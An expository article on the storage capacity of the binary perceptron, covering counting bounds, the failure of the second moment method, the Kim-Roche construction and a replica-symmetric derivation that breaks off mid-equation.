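# Storage capacity of the binary perceptron and the satisfiability threshold of random binary classifiers

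## The storage problem and the number to be found

A perceptron is a mathematical model of a neuron. It takes N input numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. In a *binary perceptron* every weight is either +1 or −1, so there are only $2^N$ possible choices of weights. Most mathematical papers call it the Ising perceptron, since physicists name two-valued variables after Ising. The storage problem is to find how many random input-output pairs a binary perceptron can reproduce with the best choice of weights.

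For large N there is a sharp threshold at about 0.8331 pairs per weight. Some setting of the weights almost certainly reproduces every pair below this ratio, and almost certainly none does above it. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, predicted 0.83 from a non-rigorous calculation in the physics of disordered magnets. The proof was completed in stages, ending in July 2026, when Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified the last open inequalities and placed the constant between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

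### The unit, the patterns and the load

The unit has weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$. A *pattern* is an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_N)$ together with a required output $y$, which is +1 or −1. In the classical version, each $x_i$ is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The unit stores the pattern if the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$ equals $y$. If M patterns must be stored at once, the *load* is $\alpha = M/N$. For example, 500 patterns on 1,000 weights give a load of 0.5.

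We can simplify calculations by removing the required output $y$. The sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ has the sign $y$ exactly when $\sum_i w_i (y x_i)$ is positive, so we can replace each input $x$ with $g = yx$ and require a positive sum every time. For example, the input (+1, −1, +1) with required output −1 becomes (−1, +1, −1) with required output +1. Because $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely, $g$ has the same distribution as $x$.

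The symmetry of the inputs lets one labeling stand in for all the others. If most entries of every input were +1, a unit with all weights at +1 would store any number of patterns whose required output is +1, while random outputs would still be hard to store. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) states the same symmetry condition for real weights.

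With the outputs absorbed, a *solution* is a weight vector that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, g_i^{\mu} \;\ge\; 0 \qquad\text{for every pattern } \mu = 1,\dots,M .$$

The factor $1/\sqrt N$ keeps the left side of order one as $N$ grows. It will matter only later, when the right side is nonzero.

Geometrically, the $2^N$ weight vectors are the corners of a cube in N dimensions. Each pattern defines a hyperplane through the origin and rules out the corners on the wrong side, so the solutions are the corners that remain after all M patterns. For N = 3, the pattern (+1, +1, +1) leaves the four weight vectors with at least two positive entries. Adding (+1, +1, −1) leaves two of them, (+1, +1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1). Adding (+1, −1, +1) leaves only (+1, +1, +1). A fourth pattern, (−1, −1, −1), rules out that one too, so in this particular sequence only the first three patterns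 can be stored together.

Let patterns arrive one at a time, and let $M_N$ be the largest number of patterns for which a solution still exists. $M_N$ is random because the patterns are. The *capacity* $\alpha^*$ is the value that $M_N/N$ approaches as $N$ grows. Researchers who study random constraint problems call it the satisfiability threshold, with each pattern as one constraint. For a unit with a million weights, the predicted limit is roughly 833,000 patterns.

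### Where the problem comes from

Krauth and Mézard studied associative memory rather than a single classifier. Their model was a network of neurons, each +1 or −1, in which every neuron repeatedly resets itself to the sign of a weighted sum of the others. The network stores a pattern if the pattern is a fixed point, meaning that no neuron changes when it updates. Ideally, a configuration that differs from the pattern in a few neurons then evolves back to it, so the network can recall a whole memory from a damaged copy.

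Each neuron in a network of N + 1 has its own perceptron problem with N weights. For each stored pattern, the values of the other N neurons are the input and the neuron's own value is the required output. If the coupling from neuron i to neuron j need not equal the coupling from j to i, the weights coming into one neuron appear in no other neuron's conditions. Krauth and Mézard (1987), in *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*, pointed out that the storage problem then splits into N + 1 separate perceptron problems with the same load. If the couplings had to be symmetric, the problem would not split this way, because each coupling would appear in the conditions of two neurons.

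Krauth and Mézard gave two reasons in 1989 for studying binary couplings. A real device can store its couplings only to finite precision, and one bit per coupling is the lowest precision possible. Binary couplings also let us directly compare how much information is put into the network with how much the couplings can hold.

Mézard (1989) notes in *The space of interactions in neural networks* that random patterns were already the usual benchmark. They contain no regularity for a learning rule to exploit, and they make the answer a single number that does not depend on the particular data. They also allow a fair comparison of learning rules. Hebb's rule, which sets each coupling to the average product of the two neurons' values over the patterns, reaches a load of about 0.14, or about 0.1 if only the signs of the couplings are kept. The capacity is the load that the best weights could reach,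 whether or not any known rule finds them.

Capacity depends on the distribution of the patterns, and the value 0.8331 applies to independent, balanced ones. In *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019) calculated the capacity of units with real weights whose inputs come in pairs that must share an output. Such a unit can store two pairs per weight when the two inputs in a pair are nearly identical, but only one when they are unrelated.

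### Cover's count for real weights

If the weights can be any real numbers, elementary counting solves the problem exactly for every N and M. This case is called the *spherical perceptron* because only the direction of the weight vector matters, so its length can be fixed. The result is usually named after Cover, though he traces versions of it to the nineteenth-century geometer Schläfli.

Take M inputs in *general position*, meaning that no N of them are linearly dependent. There are $2^M$ ways to label them with +1 and −1. Let $L(M,N)$ be the number of labelings that some real weight vector produces. Add one more input and ask what becomes of each of these labelings. Either some weight vector that produces it gives a sum of exactly zero on the new input, or none does. If one does, a tiny nudge of the weights in either direction gives the new input either label, and the old labeling has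 two extensions. Otherwise it has one. The labelings with two extensions are those that survive the extra linear condition "sum zero on the new input", and that condition removes one dimension, so there are $L(M,N-1)$ of them. Hence

$$L(M+1,N) = L(M,N) + L(M,N-1),$$

starting from $L(1,N)=2$ and $L(M,0)=0$. Unwinding the recursion gives

$$L(M,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{M-1}{k}.$$

For N = 2 and M = 4, weight vectors can produce $2(1+3) = 8$ of the 16 possible labelings. The lines through the origin perpendicular to the four inputs cut the plane into eight sectors, and the weight vectors in each sector all produce one labeling, distinct from those of the other sectors.

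At M = 2N, exactly half of the labelings are possible for every N. The sum runs over the binomial coefficients $\binom{2N-1}{k}$ from $k=0$ to $N-1$, which are the lower half of a symmetric row of Pascal's triangle. The row adds up to $2^{2N-1}$, so the lower half adds up to $2^{2N-2}$ and $L(2N,N) = 2^{2N-1}$, half of $2^{2N}$. For M ≤ N, every labeling is possible.

Dividing the formula by $2^M$ gives the fraction of labelings that are separable, which equals the probability of at most N − 1 heads in M − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The largest number of patterns that N real weights can store therefore has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get N heads. Its mean is 2N and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2N}$. For 100 weights, the mean is 200 patterns and the standard deviation is about 14. As N grows, the spread shrinks relative to N, and the ratio of patterns to weights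 converges to 2.

The probability that a random labeling is separable shows the transition sharpening:

| Weights N | Load 1.5 | Load 2 | Load 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.99998 | 0.5 | 0.0008 |

An event happens *with high probability* if its probability tends to 1 as N grows at a fixed load. The probability can still be well below 1 when N is small. At load 1.5, for example, solutions exist with high probability, even though one random problem in four has none when N = 2.

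So the capacity for real weights is 2. Inputs with ±1 entries need not be in general position (two of them can coincide, for example), but the limiting value is the same. Elizabeth Gardner later obtained this value by a replica calculation, a method that Krauth and Mézard then applied to binary weights.

Cover's argument fails for binary weights because it relies on a small nudge to the weights, and weights of ±1 cannot change by a tiny amount. The M planes still cut the space into $L(M,N)$ regions, but a region now counts only if it contains a corner of the cube, and most regions need not contain one. With N = 2 there are four corners, so at most four of the sixteen labelings are available instead of eight. Which ones are available depends on exactly where the inputs lie, so no formula in M and N alone can determine them. The solutions for binary weights are also scattered points, whereas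 those for real weights fill a single convex region that training algorithms can exploit.

### Margin, overlap and the number of solutions

The remaining terms describe the set of solutions in more detail. The unit with three weights can illustrate nearly all of these terms.

The *margin* $\kappa$ replaces the zero on the right side of the storage condition, so every weighted sum divided by $\sqrt N$ must be at least $\kappa$. For the single pattern (+1, +1, +1) and N = 3, the four solutions at margin zero have sums of 3 or 1. Dividing by $\sqrt 3$ gives 1.73 or 0.58, so a margin of 1 leaves only the all-positive vector. In an associative memory, a positive margin lets the neuron tolerate input errors. One wrong input bit changes the sum by 2, so the output stays correct when fewer than $\kappa\sqrt N/2$ bits are wrong. With N = 10,000 and $\kappa=1$, the neuron tolerates 49 wrong bits. The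 capacity falls as the margin rises, and is 0.8331 at margin zero.

A variant, the *symmetric binary perceptron*, requires each scaled sum to lie between $-\kappa$ and $+\kappa$. For the same pattern and $\kappa=1$, it accepts the six vectors with sums of ±1 and rejects the two with sums of ±3. Flipping the sign of every weight in a solution gives another solution, and this symmetry makes the model much easier to analyse.

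The *overlap* of two weight vectors is the average product of matching weights. For (+1, +1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1) it is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. An overlap of 1 means the vectors are identical, and an overlap of 0 means they agree in half the places, as two random vectors do on average. The symbol $q$ stands for the overlap of two typical solutions of the same problem, so $q = 0.5$ means that they agree in three weights out of four. A solution is *isolated* if every other solution differs from it in more than some fixed small fraction of the weights. With N = 1,000 and a fraction of 1%, every other solution must differ in more than ten weights.

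The *solution entropy* is the natural logarithm of the number of solutions, divided by N. With no patterns, all $2^N$ vectors are solutions, so the entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If two of the eight vectors at N = 3 are solutions, it is $(\ln 2)/3 \approx 0.23$. The logarithm is useful because the counts are enormous. At N = 1,000, an entropy of 0.1 means $e^{100}$ solutions, or about $10^{43}$. Adding patterns lowers the entropy, and solutions run out roughly where it reaches zero.

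The entropy has to be defined carefully, because the number of solutions varies from one set of random patterns to the next and its average can be very misleading. For example, there are 512 ways to pick three ±1 patterns for three weights. Of these, 168 have no solution, 192 have one, 144 have two, and 8 have four. The average is exactly 1, yet about a third of the problems are unsolvable.

The gap becomes enormous at large N. Any one weight vector satisfies any one random pattern with probability ½, so the average number of solutions is $2^{N-M}$. For N = 1,000 and M = 833 that is more than $10^{50}$, even though a typical problem at this load is close to having no solutions. *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron* (Huang, 2024) explains that rare sets of patterns, whose solutions cluster around an unusual centre, dominate the average. The capacity depends on the *typical* count,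 which is the count almost every problem has and is exponentially smaller than the average.

Averages are still useful because they can be calculated and they constrain the probability that a solution exists. By the *first moment method*, if the average number of solutions tends to zero, almost every problem has none. By the *second moment method*, the probability that a solution exists is at least the square of the average number of solutions divided by the average of the square. In the three-weight example the average of the square is 1.75, so at least 57% of problems have solutions, and the true figure is 67%.

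### Gaussian and ±1 patterns

Many calculations and nearly all of the proofs replace the ±1 entries of the patterns with Gaussian random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. The capacity stays the same because each weighted sum adds many small independent terms and is nearly Gaussian for either kind of entry. Krauth and Mézard noted that any distribution with that mean and variance would give the same capacity, and Nakajima and Sun (2022) proved this in *Sharp threshold sequence and universality for Ising perceptron models*.

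For small N, the choice between ±1 and Gaussian patterns does matter. With weights (+1, +1), the pattern (+1, −1) gives a sum of zero, and we need a convention for whether it counts as stored. Gaussian patterns avoid such ties, so they are convenient for simulating small systems.

### From the definition to a certified number

1. Fix the model: binary weights, margin zero, independent patterns with mean 0 and variance 1, and $M_N$ as the quantity of interest.
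2. Bound $M_N/N$ from above using the average number of solutions. This is quick and gives a ceiling of 1.
3. Calculate the typical solution entropy as a function of the load, using the replica method. The result is an explicit formula in the load, the overlap $q$ and one companion variable, and two equations determine $q$ and its companion.
4. Find the load at which this entropy vanishes, and check that it is the right candidate. The same equations offer a rival value of $4/\pi \approx 1.27$, which the ceiling of 1 already excludes.
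5. Compare the candidate with small systems, where a computer can try every weight vector.
6. Prove that solutions exist at every load below the candidate. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity Lower Bound for the Ising Perceptron*, did this with a second moment argument on a carefully chosen subset of the solutions. Their argument yields a probability that stays away from zero, and separate theorems on the abruptness of the transition raise it to near certainty.
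7. Prove that no solutions exist at any load above it, which Huang did.
8. Verify the numerical conditions. Both proofs assumed that a certain explicit function, of one variable for Ding and Sun and of two for Huang, never rises above zero. Shmalo established both inequalities with interval arithmetic, in which the computer carries a guaranteed error range through every operation, and enclosed $\alpha^*$ itself in the same way.

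## Bounding the capacity by counting solutions

The quickest bound on the capacity comes from the mean number of solutions. Let $Z$ be the number of solutions for a random set of $M$ patterns. Each of the $2^N$ weight vectors satisfies all $M$ patterns with probability $2^{-M}$, so the mean $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ is $2^{N-M}$. Since $Z$ is at least 1 whenever a solution exists, the probability that one exists is at most $2^{N-M}$. With 1,000 weights and 1,010 patterns, this probability is at most 1 in 1,024. At any fixed load $M/N$ above 1, it shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows, so the capacity is at most 1. Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024), in *A Note on the Capacity of the Binary Perceptron*, call this bound trivial.

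Ties, where a weighted sum is exactly zero, do not affect the bound. If N is even and the patterns have ±1 entries, a tie occurs with probability about $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$, or 2.5% at N = 1,000. Counting ties as stored multiplies the mean number of solutions by roughly $e^{0.8\,\alpha\sqrt N}$, which is negligible next to $2^{N-M}$.

A positive margin $\kappa$ lowers the upper bound on the capacity. The mean number of solutions becomes $2^N H(\kappa)^M$, where $H(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $\kappa$, and the bound becomes $\ln 2 / (-\ln H(\kappa))$. At $\kappa = 1$ the bound is 0.377.

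This upper bound is crude, but it revealed a mistake in Gardner and Derrida's replica calculation for binary weights. The calculation gave a capacity above the bound, as Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019) recall in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons*.

### The bound as a limit on information

Counting labelings gives the same bound. For any M inputs, each weight vector produces exactly one labeling, so the $2^N$ weight vectors produce at most $2^N$ of the $2^M$ possible labelings. A random labeling is one of these with probability at most $2^{N-M}$, however the inputs are chosen.

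The M required outputs are M random bits. If the weights reproduce them, anyone with the inputs can recover those bits from the weights, and N one-bit weights cannot encode more than N random bits. At its capacity the binary perceptron stores about 0.833 bits per weight, compared with this limit of one. A perceptron with real weights can store two patterns per weight because a real number can carry more than one bit.

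To reach a load of 1, the weight vectors would have to be spread almost evenly over the labelings. With 1,000 weights and 900 inputs, the load is 0.9. If each weight vector were assigned a labeling independently at random, every labeling would receive very nearly $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) weight vectors. But 0.9 is above the capacity, so for large N the weight vectors produce only a vanishing fraction of the labelings, and a typical labeling receives none.

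The crowding is easy to see with two weights and two Gaussian inputs. The output is the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the input entry with the larger absolute value determines which term sets that sign, so each input's label depends on only one weight. Half the time the two labels depend on different weights, and each of the four labelings comes from exactly one weight vector. Otherwise both labels depend on the same weight, so two labelings come from two weight vectors each and two come from none. A random labeling is therefore unachievable with probability ¼, even though there are as many weight vectors as labelings.

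### Why the second moment fails

A lower bound on the capacity requires some control over this unevenness, for which the natural measure is $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$. The second moment method works only if its lower bound on the probability that a solution exists, $\mathbb{E}[Z]^2/\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$, stays bounded away from zero as $N$ grows. *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (Altarelli, Monasson and colleagues, 2008) carries out the calculation.

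$Z^2$ counts ordered pairs of solutions, so we need the probability that two given weight vectors both satisfy the same pattern. Let $\rho$ be their overlap. The angle between them is $\arccos\rho$. Only the part of the pattern lying in the plane of the two vectors matters, and for a Gaussian pattern its direction in that plane is uniformly random. Each vector accepts half of the circle of directions, and the two half-circles share an arc of length $\pi-\arccos\rho$. Dividing by $2\pi$ gives

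$$p(\rho) = \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

For two unrelated vectors this is ¼, as if they were independent. It rises to ½ for identical vectors and falls to 0 for opposite ones.

There are $2^N\binom{N}{N(1+\rho)/2}$ ordered pairs with overlap $\rho$, and each pair satisfies all M patterns with probability $p(\rho)^M$. Summing over $\rho$ gives $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$. For large N the sum grows like $e^{N\max G}$, where

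$$G(\rho) = \ln 2 - \frac{1+\rho}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{2} - \frac{1-\rho}{2}\ln\frac{1-\rho}{2} + \alpha\ln\!\left(\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}\right).$$

At $\rho=0$ this equals $2(1-\alpha)\ln 2$, which is exactly the exponent of $\mathbb{E}[Z]^2$. The method can therefore work only if $G$ has its maximum at $\rho=0$. The terms that count pairs do peak there, so they have zero slope. The last term has slope

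$$G'(0) = \alpha\cdot\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/4} = \frac{2\alpha}{\pi}.$$

This is positive at every positive load, so the maximum always lies at some $\rho>0$, and $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$ is exponentially larger than $\mathbb{E}[Z]^2$.

At load 0.5 the maximum is near $\rho=0.27$, where $G$ is about 0.043 higher than at zero. For 1,000 weights that makes $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$ around $10^{19}$ times $\mathbb{E}[Z]^2$. The method then guarantees only that a solution exists with probability at least about $10^{-19}$, while the true probability is close to 1. At lower loads the method still fails, but only with more weights. For small $\alpha$ the excess in $G$ is about $2\alpha^2/\pi^2$, so at load 0.01 it is harmless with 1,000 weights, but with a million it makes $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$ more than $10^8$ times $\mathbb{E}[Z]^2$.

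### The shared direction of the solutions

The cause is that the solutions of one problem are biased toward a common direction, and the strength of this bias varies between pattern sets. The average overlap over all pairs of solutions equals the squared length of the mean solution vector divided by N, so if solutions overlap positively on average, their mean is not zero. Huang identifies fluctuations of this mean as the reason both moments are misleading.

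We can see the lean by adding up the patterns. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the i-th entries of all M patterns, divided by $\sqrt M$. If the patterns are Gaussian, the $s_i$ are N independent standard normal variables, so the average of $s_i^2$ is close to 1 for almost every pattern set.

Suppose that a vector $w$ is a solution. Its scaled sum with each pattern is then a normal variable conditioned to be positive, which has mean $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$. Summing over the patterns gives an average $w_i s_i$ of about $\sqrt{2\alpha/\pi}$, so $w$ points partly along $s$. The conditioning also lengthens $s$, raising the average of $s_i^2$ to about $1+2\alpha/\pi$, which is 1.53 at load 0.833.

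The mean $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ weights each pattern set by its number of solutions, so nearly all of it comes from exponentially rare sets in which the average of $s_i^2$ is near 1.53.

The same observation shows that the capacity is strictly below 1, at least for Gaussian patterns. If we count solutions only in pattern sets where the average of $s_i^2$ is close to 1, which includes almost all sets, the mean count drops from $2^{N-M}$ to $2^{N-M}e^{-cN}$ for some positive $c$. This goes to zero even at loads slightly below 1, because $2^{N-M}$ grows more slowly there than $e^{cN}$, so almost every pattern set at those loads has no solution.

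Altarelli and colleagues describe the general pattern. Suppose the probability of finding solution entropy $s$ is roughly $e^{N L(s)}$, where $L$ is zero at the typical entropy and negative elsewhere. The $s$ that maximises $L(s)+ns$ then dominates the mean of $Z^n$. Higher moments give more weight to rarer pattern sets with more solutions, and even at $n=1$ the maximum is not at the typical entropy.

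If $w$ and $-w$ always satisfied the same constraints, $p(\rho)$ would be symmetric around $\rho=0$ and its slope there would be zero. This is the case in the symmetric binary perceptron, where Aubin and colleagues found that the first and second moments are enough to locate the capacity.

### Kim, Roche and Talagrand

In the 1990s two proofs partly got around these difficulties using combinatorics and probability. Kim and Roche gave one of them in *On the Optimal Capacity of Binary Neural Networks* (1995). The journal version, *Covering cubes by random half cubes, with applications to binary neural networks* (1998), treats the problem as finding how many random corners of the cube we must choose so that every corner has a negative inner product with at least one of them. Each chosen corner is a pattern, and the cube is covered once no solution remains.

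Kim and Roche proved that, with high probability, the capacity is at least 0.005 and at most 0.9963. In 1999, Michel Talagrand gave a different proof, with a positive constant as the lower bound and $1-\varepsilon$ as the upper bound, where $\varepsilon$ is positive but not explicit. Xu (2019) states in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* that bounds of this kind hold except with exponentially small probability, and that Talagrand's proof can be adapted to any fixed margin. An argument that Krauth and Mézard outlined in 1989 has since lowered the upper bound to 0.847. In *Intersecting random half spaces with a cube* (2002), Talagrand calculated the typical number of solutions when M is a small proportion of N.

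The lower bound of 0.005 comes from an explicit procedure for choosing the weights. It builds on the majority rule, which sets each weight to the sign of the sum of the corresponding entries over all patterns. Each pattern's weighted sum then has a positive mean of about $N\sqrt{2/(\pi M)}$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt N$. The mean is therefore about $\sqrt{2/(\pi\alpha)}$ standard deviations, which does not grow with N at a fixed load, so a fixed fraction of patterns fails however large N is. Chayti (2021), in *Capacity of binary perceptrons with binary inputs*, gives the exact limit of the rule, about $N/(\pi\ln N)$ patterns, and proves that no rule that sets each weight from its own column of entries alone can do better.

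Kim and Roche set most of the weights by majority and kept the remainder to repair the patterns with the lowest sums. *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) lists the block sizes:

1. Set the first 99.5% of the weights by majority over all patterns.
2. Calculate every pattern's partial sum and pick out the lowest ones, $10^{-8}N$ of them.
3. Set the next block of weights by majority over those patterns alone.
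4. Repeat with fewer voters and a smaller block, until every weight is set.

A majority among few voters gives each of them a large advantage. The first four stages, for a load of 0.005, look like this:

| Stage | Share of weights set | Patterns voting | Mean gain of a voter | Random shift of a non-voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | all | $11\sqrt N$ | none |
| 1 | 0.5% | $10^{-8}N$ | $40\sqrt N$ | $0.07\sqrt N$ |
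| 2 | 0.01% | $10^{-12}N$ | $80\sqrt N$ | $0.01\sqrt N$ |
| 3 | 0.000001% | $10^{-24}N$ | $8{,}000\sqrt N$ | $0.0001\sqrt N$ |

Patterns left out of a stage's vote see only random changes to their sums. The proof controls these changes with a floor on the sums that halves at every stage. After stage 0, all but $10^{-8}N$ patterns have sums above $2\sqrt N$. The next floors are $\sqrt N$ and $\sqrt N/2$. Because the blocks shrink much faster than the floor, the random changes almost never push a sum from above one floor to below the next. About $\log\log N$ stages suffice, and the last block raises the remaining low sums above zero.

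The hard part of the proof is that the votes make the patterns' sums depend on one another. The patterns are exchangeable, meaning that relabeling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so Kim and Roche could compare small groups of these sums with independent variables. The probability that the whole procedure fails shrinks faster than 1/N.

The figure of 0.005 applies only in the limit of large N. At that load, the plain majority rule puts the average pattern more than 11 standard deviations above zero, so it fails on about one pattern in $10^{29}$, and a failure becomes likely only with some $10^{31}$ weights. In Chayti's statement of the theorem, the procedure includes a repair stage only when N exceeds $10^{200}$. The procedure established that the capacity does not tend to zero as N grows. Fast algorithms with proven guarantees now reach much higher loads, up to 0.327 in *The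 Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026).

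## Setting up the replica calculation

In 1987 Elizabeth Gardner found a way to avoid the misleading averages, and in 1988 she worked it out in full. She asked what fraction of all weight vectors stores a given set of patterns, whereas earlier researchers had asked how many patterns a given learning rule could store. She treated real weights first and then, with Bernard Derrida, binary ones. She used the replica method, which physicists had developed for spin glasses, magnets whose interactions are random but fixed. In the perceptron, the patterns correspond to the fixed interactions and the weights to the spins.

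### Averaging the logarithm

Let $\Theta(x)$ be 1 when $x\ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. A product of such steps is 1 if a weight vector satisfies every pattern and 0 if it fails any of them, so the number of solutions is

$$Z=\sum_{w\in\{\pm1\}^N}\ \prod_{\mu=1}^{M}\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i g_i^\mu-\kappa\right).$$

Each new pattern multiplies $Z$ by a random fraction, so $\ln Z$ is a sum of many random terms. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, uses this to explain why the logarithm is the right quantity to average. A long sum usually stays close to its mean, so the average of $\ln Z$ gives the typical count. This average cannot exceed the logarithm of the average count, so the typical entropy is at most the first-moment exponent $\ln 2+\alpha\ln\Psi(\kappa)$, where $\Psi$ is the Gaussian upper tail, written as $H$ in the previous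 section.

$Z$ can be zero, as it often is in the three-weight example, and then $\ln Z$ is minus infinity. Gardner and Derrida avoided this by multiplying a weight vector's contribution by $e^{-\beta}$ instead of 0 for each pattern it violates, then taking $\beta$ to infinity at the end. Working with $Z$ directly and ignoring the problem gives the same final formula with a shorter derivation.

The average of a logarithm is hard to calculate, but the averages of powers are easier. For small $n$, $Z^n=e^{n\ln Z}\approx 1+n\ln Z$, so

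$$\mathbb E[\ln Z]=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{\mathbb E[Z^n]-1}{n}.$$

Suppose half of all problems have one solution and half have four. The average of $\ln Z$ is then $\tfrac12\ln 4\approx0.693$. The ratio $(\mathbb{E}[Z^n]-1)/n$ is 3.75 at $n=2$, 1.5 at $n=1$, 0.743 at $n=0.1$ and 0.698 at $n=0.01$. The bias toward problems with many solutions disappears as $n$ goes to 0.

### Averaging over the patterns

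When $n$ is a whole number, $Z^n$ counts the ordered lists of $n$ solutions, repeats allowed. Physicists call the $n$ weight vectors $w^1,\dots,w^n$ replicas. For fixed patterns, the replicas range over the solutions independently, but averaging over the patterns couples them because the same random patterns constrain every replica.

For one Gaussian pattern, the $n$ scaled sums $u_a=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i w_i^a g_i$ are jointly Gaussian. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance of $u_a$ and $u_b$ is the overlap $q_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_i w_i^aw_i^b$. The probability $P_n$ that all $n$ sums reach $\kappa$ therefore depends on the weights only through the overlaps. Since the patterns are independent,

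$$\mathbb E[Z^n]=\sum_{w^1,\dots,w^n}P_n(\{q_{ab}\})^{M}.$$

This is exact for Gaussian patterns. For ±1 patterns it holds only approximately, because the sums are then only nearly Gaussian.

The next step is to group the lists of weight vectors by their overlaps. There are exponentially many lists but only a polynomial number of possible overlap matrices, so the matrix with the largest total contribution determines the exponent of $\mathbb E[Z^n]$. Physicists call this a saddle-point evaluation, and it is rigorous for a fixed whole number $n$. When $n=2$ there is a single overlap, and this is the second moment calculation of the previous section.

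For larger $n$ the best matrix is hard to find, and Gardner assumed that all its off-diagonal entries equal one number $q$. This assumption, called replica symmetry, is not rigorous. The copies are interchangeable, but the largest contribution may come from unequal overlaps. If solutions formed tight clusters, for example, two copies in the same cluster would overlap more than two copies in different ones.

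Under this assumption we need the number of lists in which every pair of copies has overlap $q$. Consider the $n$ values that the copies assign to one weight, $(w^1,\dots,w^n)$. Give each such combination a probability proportional to $\exp(\psi\sum_{a<b}w^aw^b)$ and choose $\psi$ so that the average of each product $w^aw^b$ is $q$. The entropy of this distribution is the logarithm of the number of lists, per weight. The parameter $\psi$ is the variable *conjugate* to $q$, and raising it makes the copies agree more often. The result is

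$$\frac1N\ln\mathbb E[Z^n]\;\to\;-\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\psi q+\ln\!\!\sum_{w\in\{\pm1\}^n}\!\!e^{\psi\sum_{a<b}w^aw^b}+\alpha\ln P_n(q).$$

### Removing the copies

Both remaining terms simplify if we introduce one shared standard normal variable $z$. We write $\mathbb E$ for the average over $z$.

In the middle term, $\sum_{a<b}w^aw^b=\tfrac12\big[(\sum_a w^a)^2-n\big]$. The identity $e^{b^2/2}=\mathbb E[e^{bz}]$ turns the square into a linear expression in the $w^a$, and the sum over each copy then separates:

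$$\sum_{w\in\{\pm1\}^n}e^{\psi\sum_{a<b}w^aw^b}=e^{-n\psi/2}\;\mathbb E\big[(2\cosh\sqrt\psi z)^n\big].$$

In the last term, $n$ Gaussian variables with variance 1 and common covariance $q$ can be written as $u_a=\sqrt q\,z+\sqrt{1-q}\,\xi_a$, where the $\xi_a$ are independent standard normal variables. Once $z$ is known the $u_a$ are independent, so

$$P_n(q)=\mathbb E\!\left[\Psi\!\left(\frac{\kappa-\sqrt q\,z}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right)^{\!n}\right].$$

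Since $n$ now appears only as an exponent or factor, the expressions make sense for any positive real $n$. We can divide by $n$ and let $n$ go to 0, using the limit $\frac1n\ln\mathbb E[X^n]\to\mathbb E[\ln X]$.

Two things in this step are not rigorous. First, the calculation holds for whole numbers $n$, and a function's values at whole numbers do not determine it near 0. Adding a multiple of $\sin(\pi n)$, for example, changes none of those values but changes the slope at 0. Second, the limits are in the wrong order, because the identity for the logarithm requires $n\to0$ at fixed $N$, but the calculation sent $N$ to infinity first. Aubin and colleagues call the method heuristic because of this exchange of limits.

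The final formula for the typical entropy of the binary perceptron is

$$\mathcal G(\alpha,q,\psi)=-\frac{\psi(1-q)}{2}+\mathbb E\ln\!\big(2\cosh\sqrt\psi\,z\big)+\alpha\,\mathbb E\ln\Psi\!\left(\frac{\kappa-\sqrt q\,z}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right),$$

evaluated where its derivatives with respect to $q$ and $\psi$ are zero. For $n\ge2$ the relevant $q$ maximises the exponent. But the number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$, becomes negative when $n$ is below 1, and after eliminating $\psi$ the rule is to minimise over $q$. At $q=\psi=0$ the formula equals the first-moment exponent, so the minimum respects that upper bound.

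### What the terms measure

At the stationary point, the derivatives of $\mathcal G$ with respect to $q$ and $\psi$ vanish, so its derivative with respect to the load $\alpha$ comes only from the explicit $\alpha$. Since $\ln Z\approx N\mathcal G$ with $\alpha=M/N$, adding one pattern changes $\ln Z$ by $\mathbb E\ln\Psi(\cdot)$, the factor multiplying $\alpha$. Adding one weight at a fixed number of patterns changes $\ln Z$ by the sum of the other two terms. Physicists call the pattern term energetic and the weight terms entropic. With no patterns, $q$ and $\psi$ are zero and the entropic part is $\ln2$.

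Across the existing solutions, a new pattern's scaled sum has a mean that varies from pattern to pattern like $\sqrt q\,z$, and variance $1-q$ around that mean. So $\Psi((\kappa-\sqrt q\,z)/\sqrt{1-q})$ is the fraction of those solutions that also satisfy the new pattern.

At $q=\tfrac12$ and $\kappa=0$, this fraction is $\Psi(-z)$, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. On average half of the solutions remain, but the average logarithm of the fraction is −1, so each pattern typically reduces the number of solutions by a factor of $e\approx2.72$ rather than 2.

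### The two stationarity equations

The derivative with respect to $\psi$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal G}{\partial\psi}=-\frac{1-q}{2}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt\psi}\,\mathbb E\big[z\tanh(\sqrt\psi\,z)\big].$$

Gaussian integration by parts, $\mathbb E[zf(z)]=\mathbb E[f'(z)]$, turns the last average into $\sqrt\psi\,(1-\mathbb E\tanh^2(\sqrt\psi z))$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

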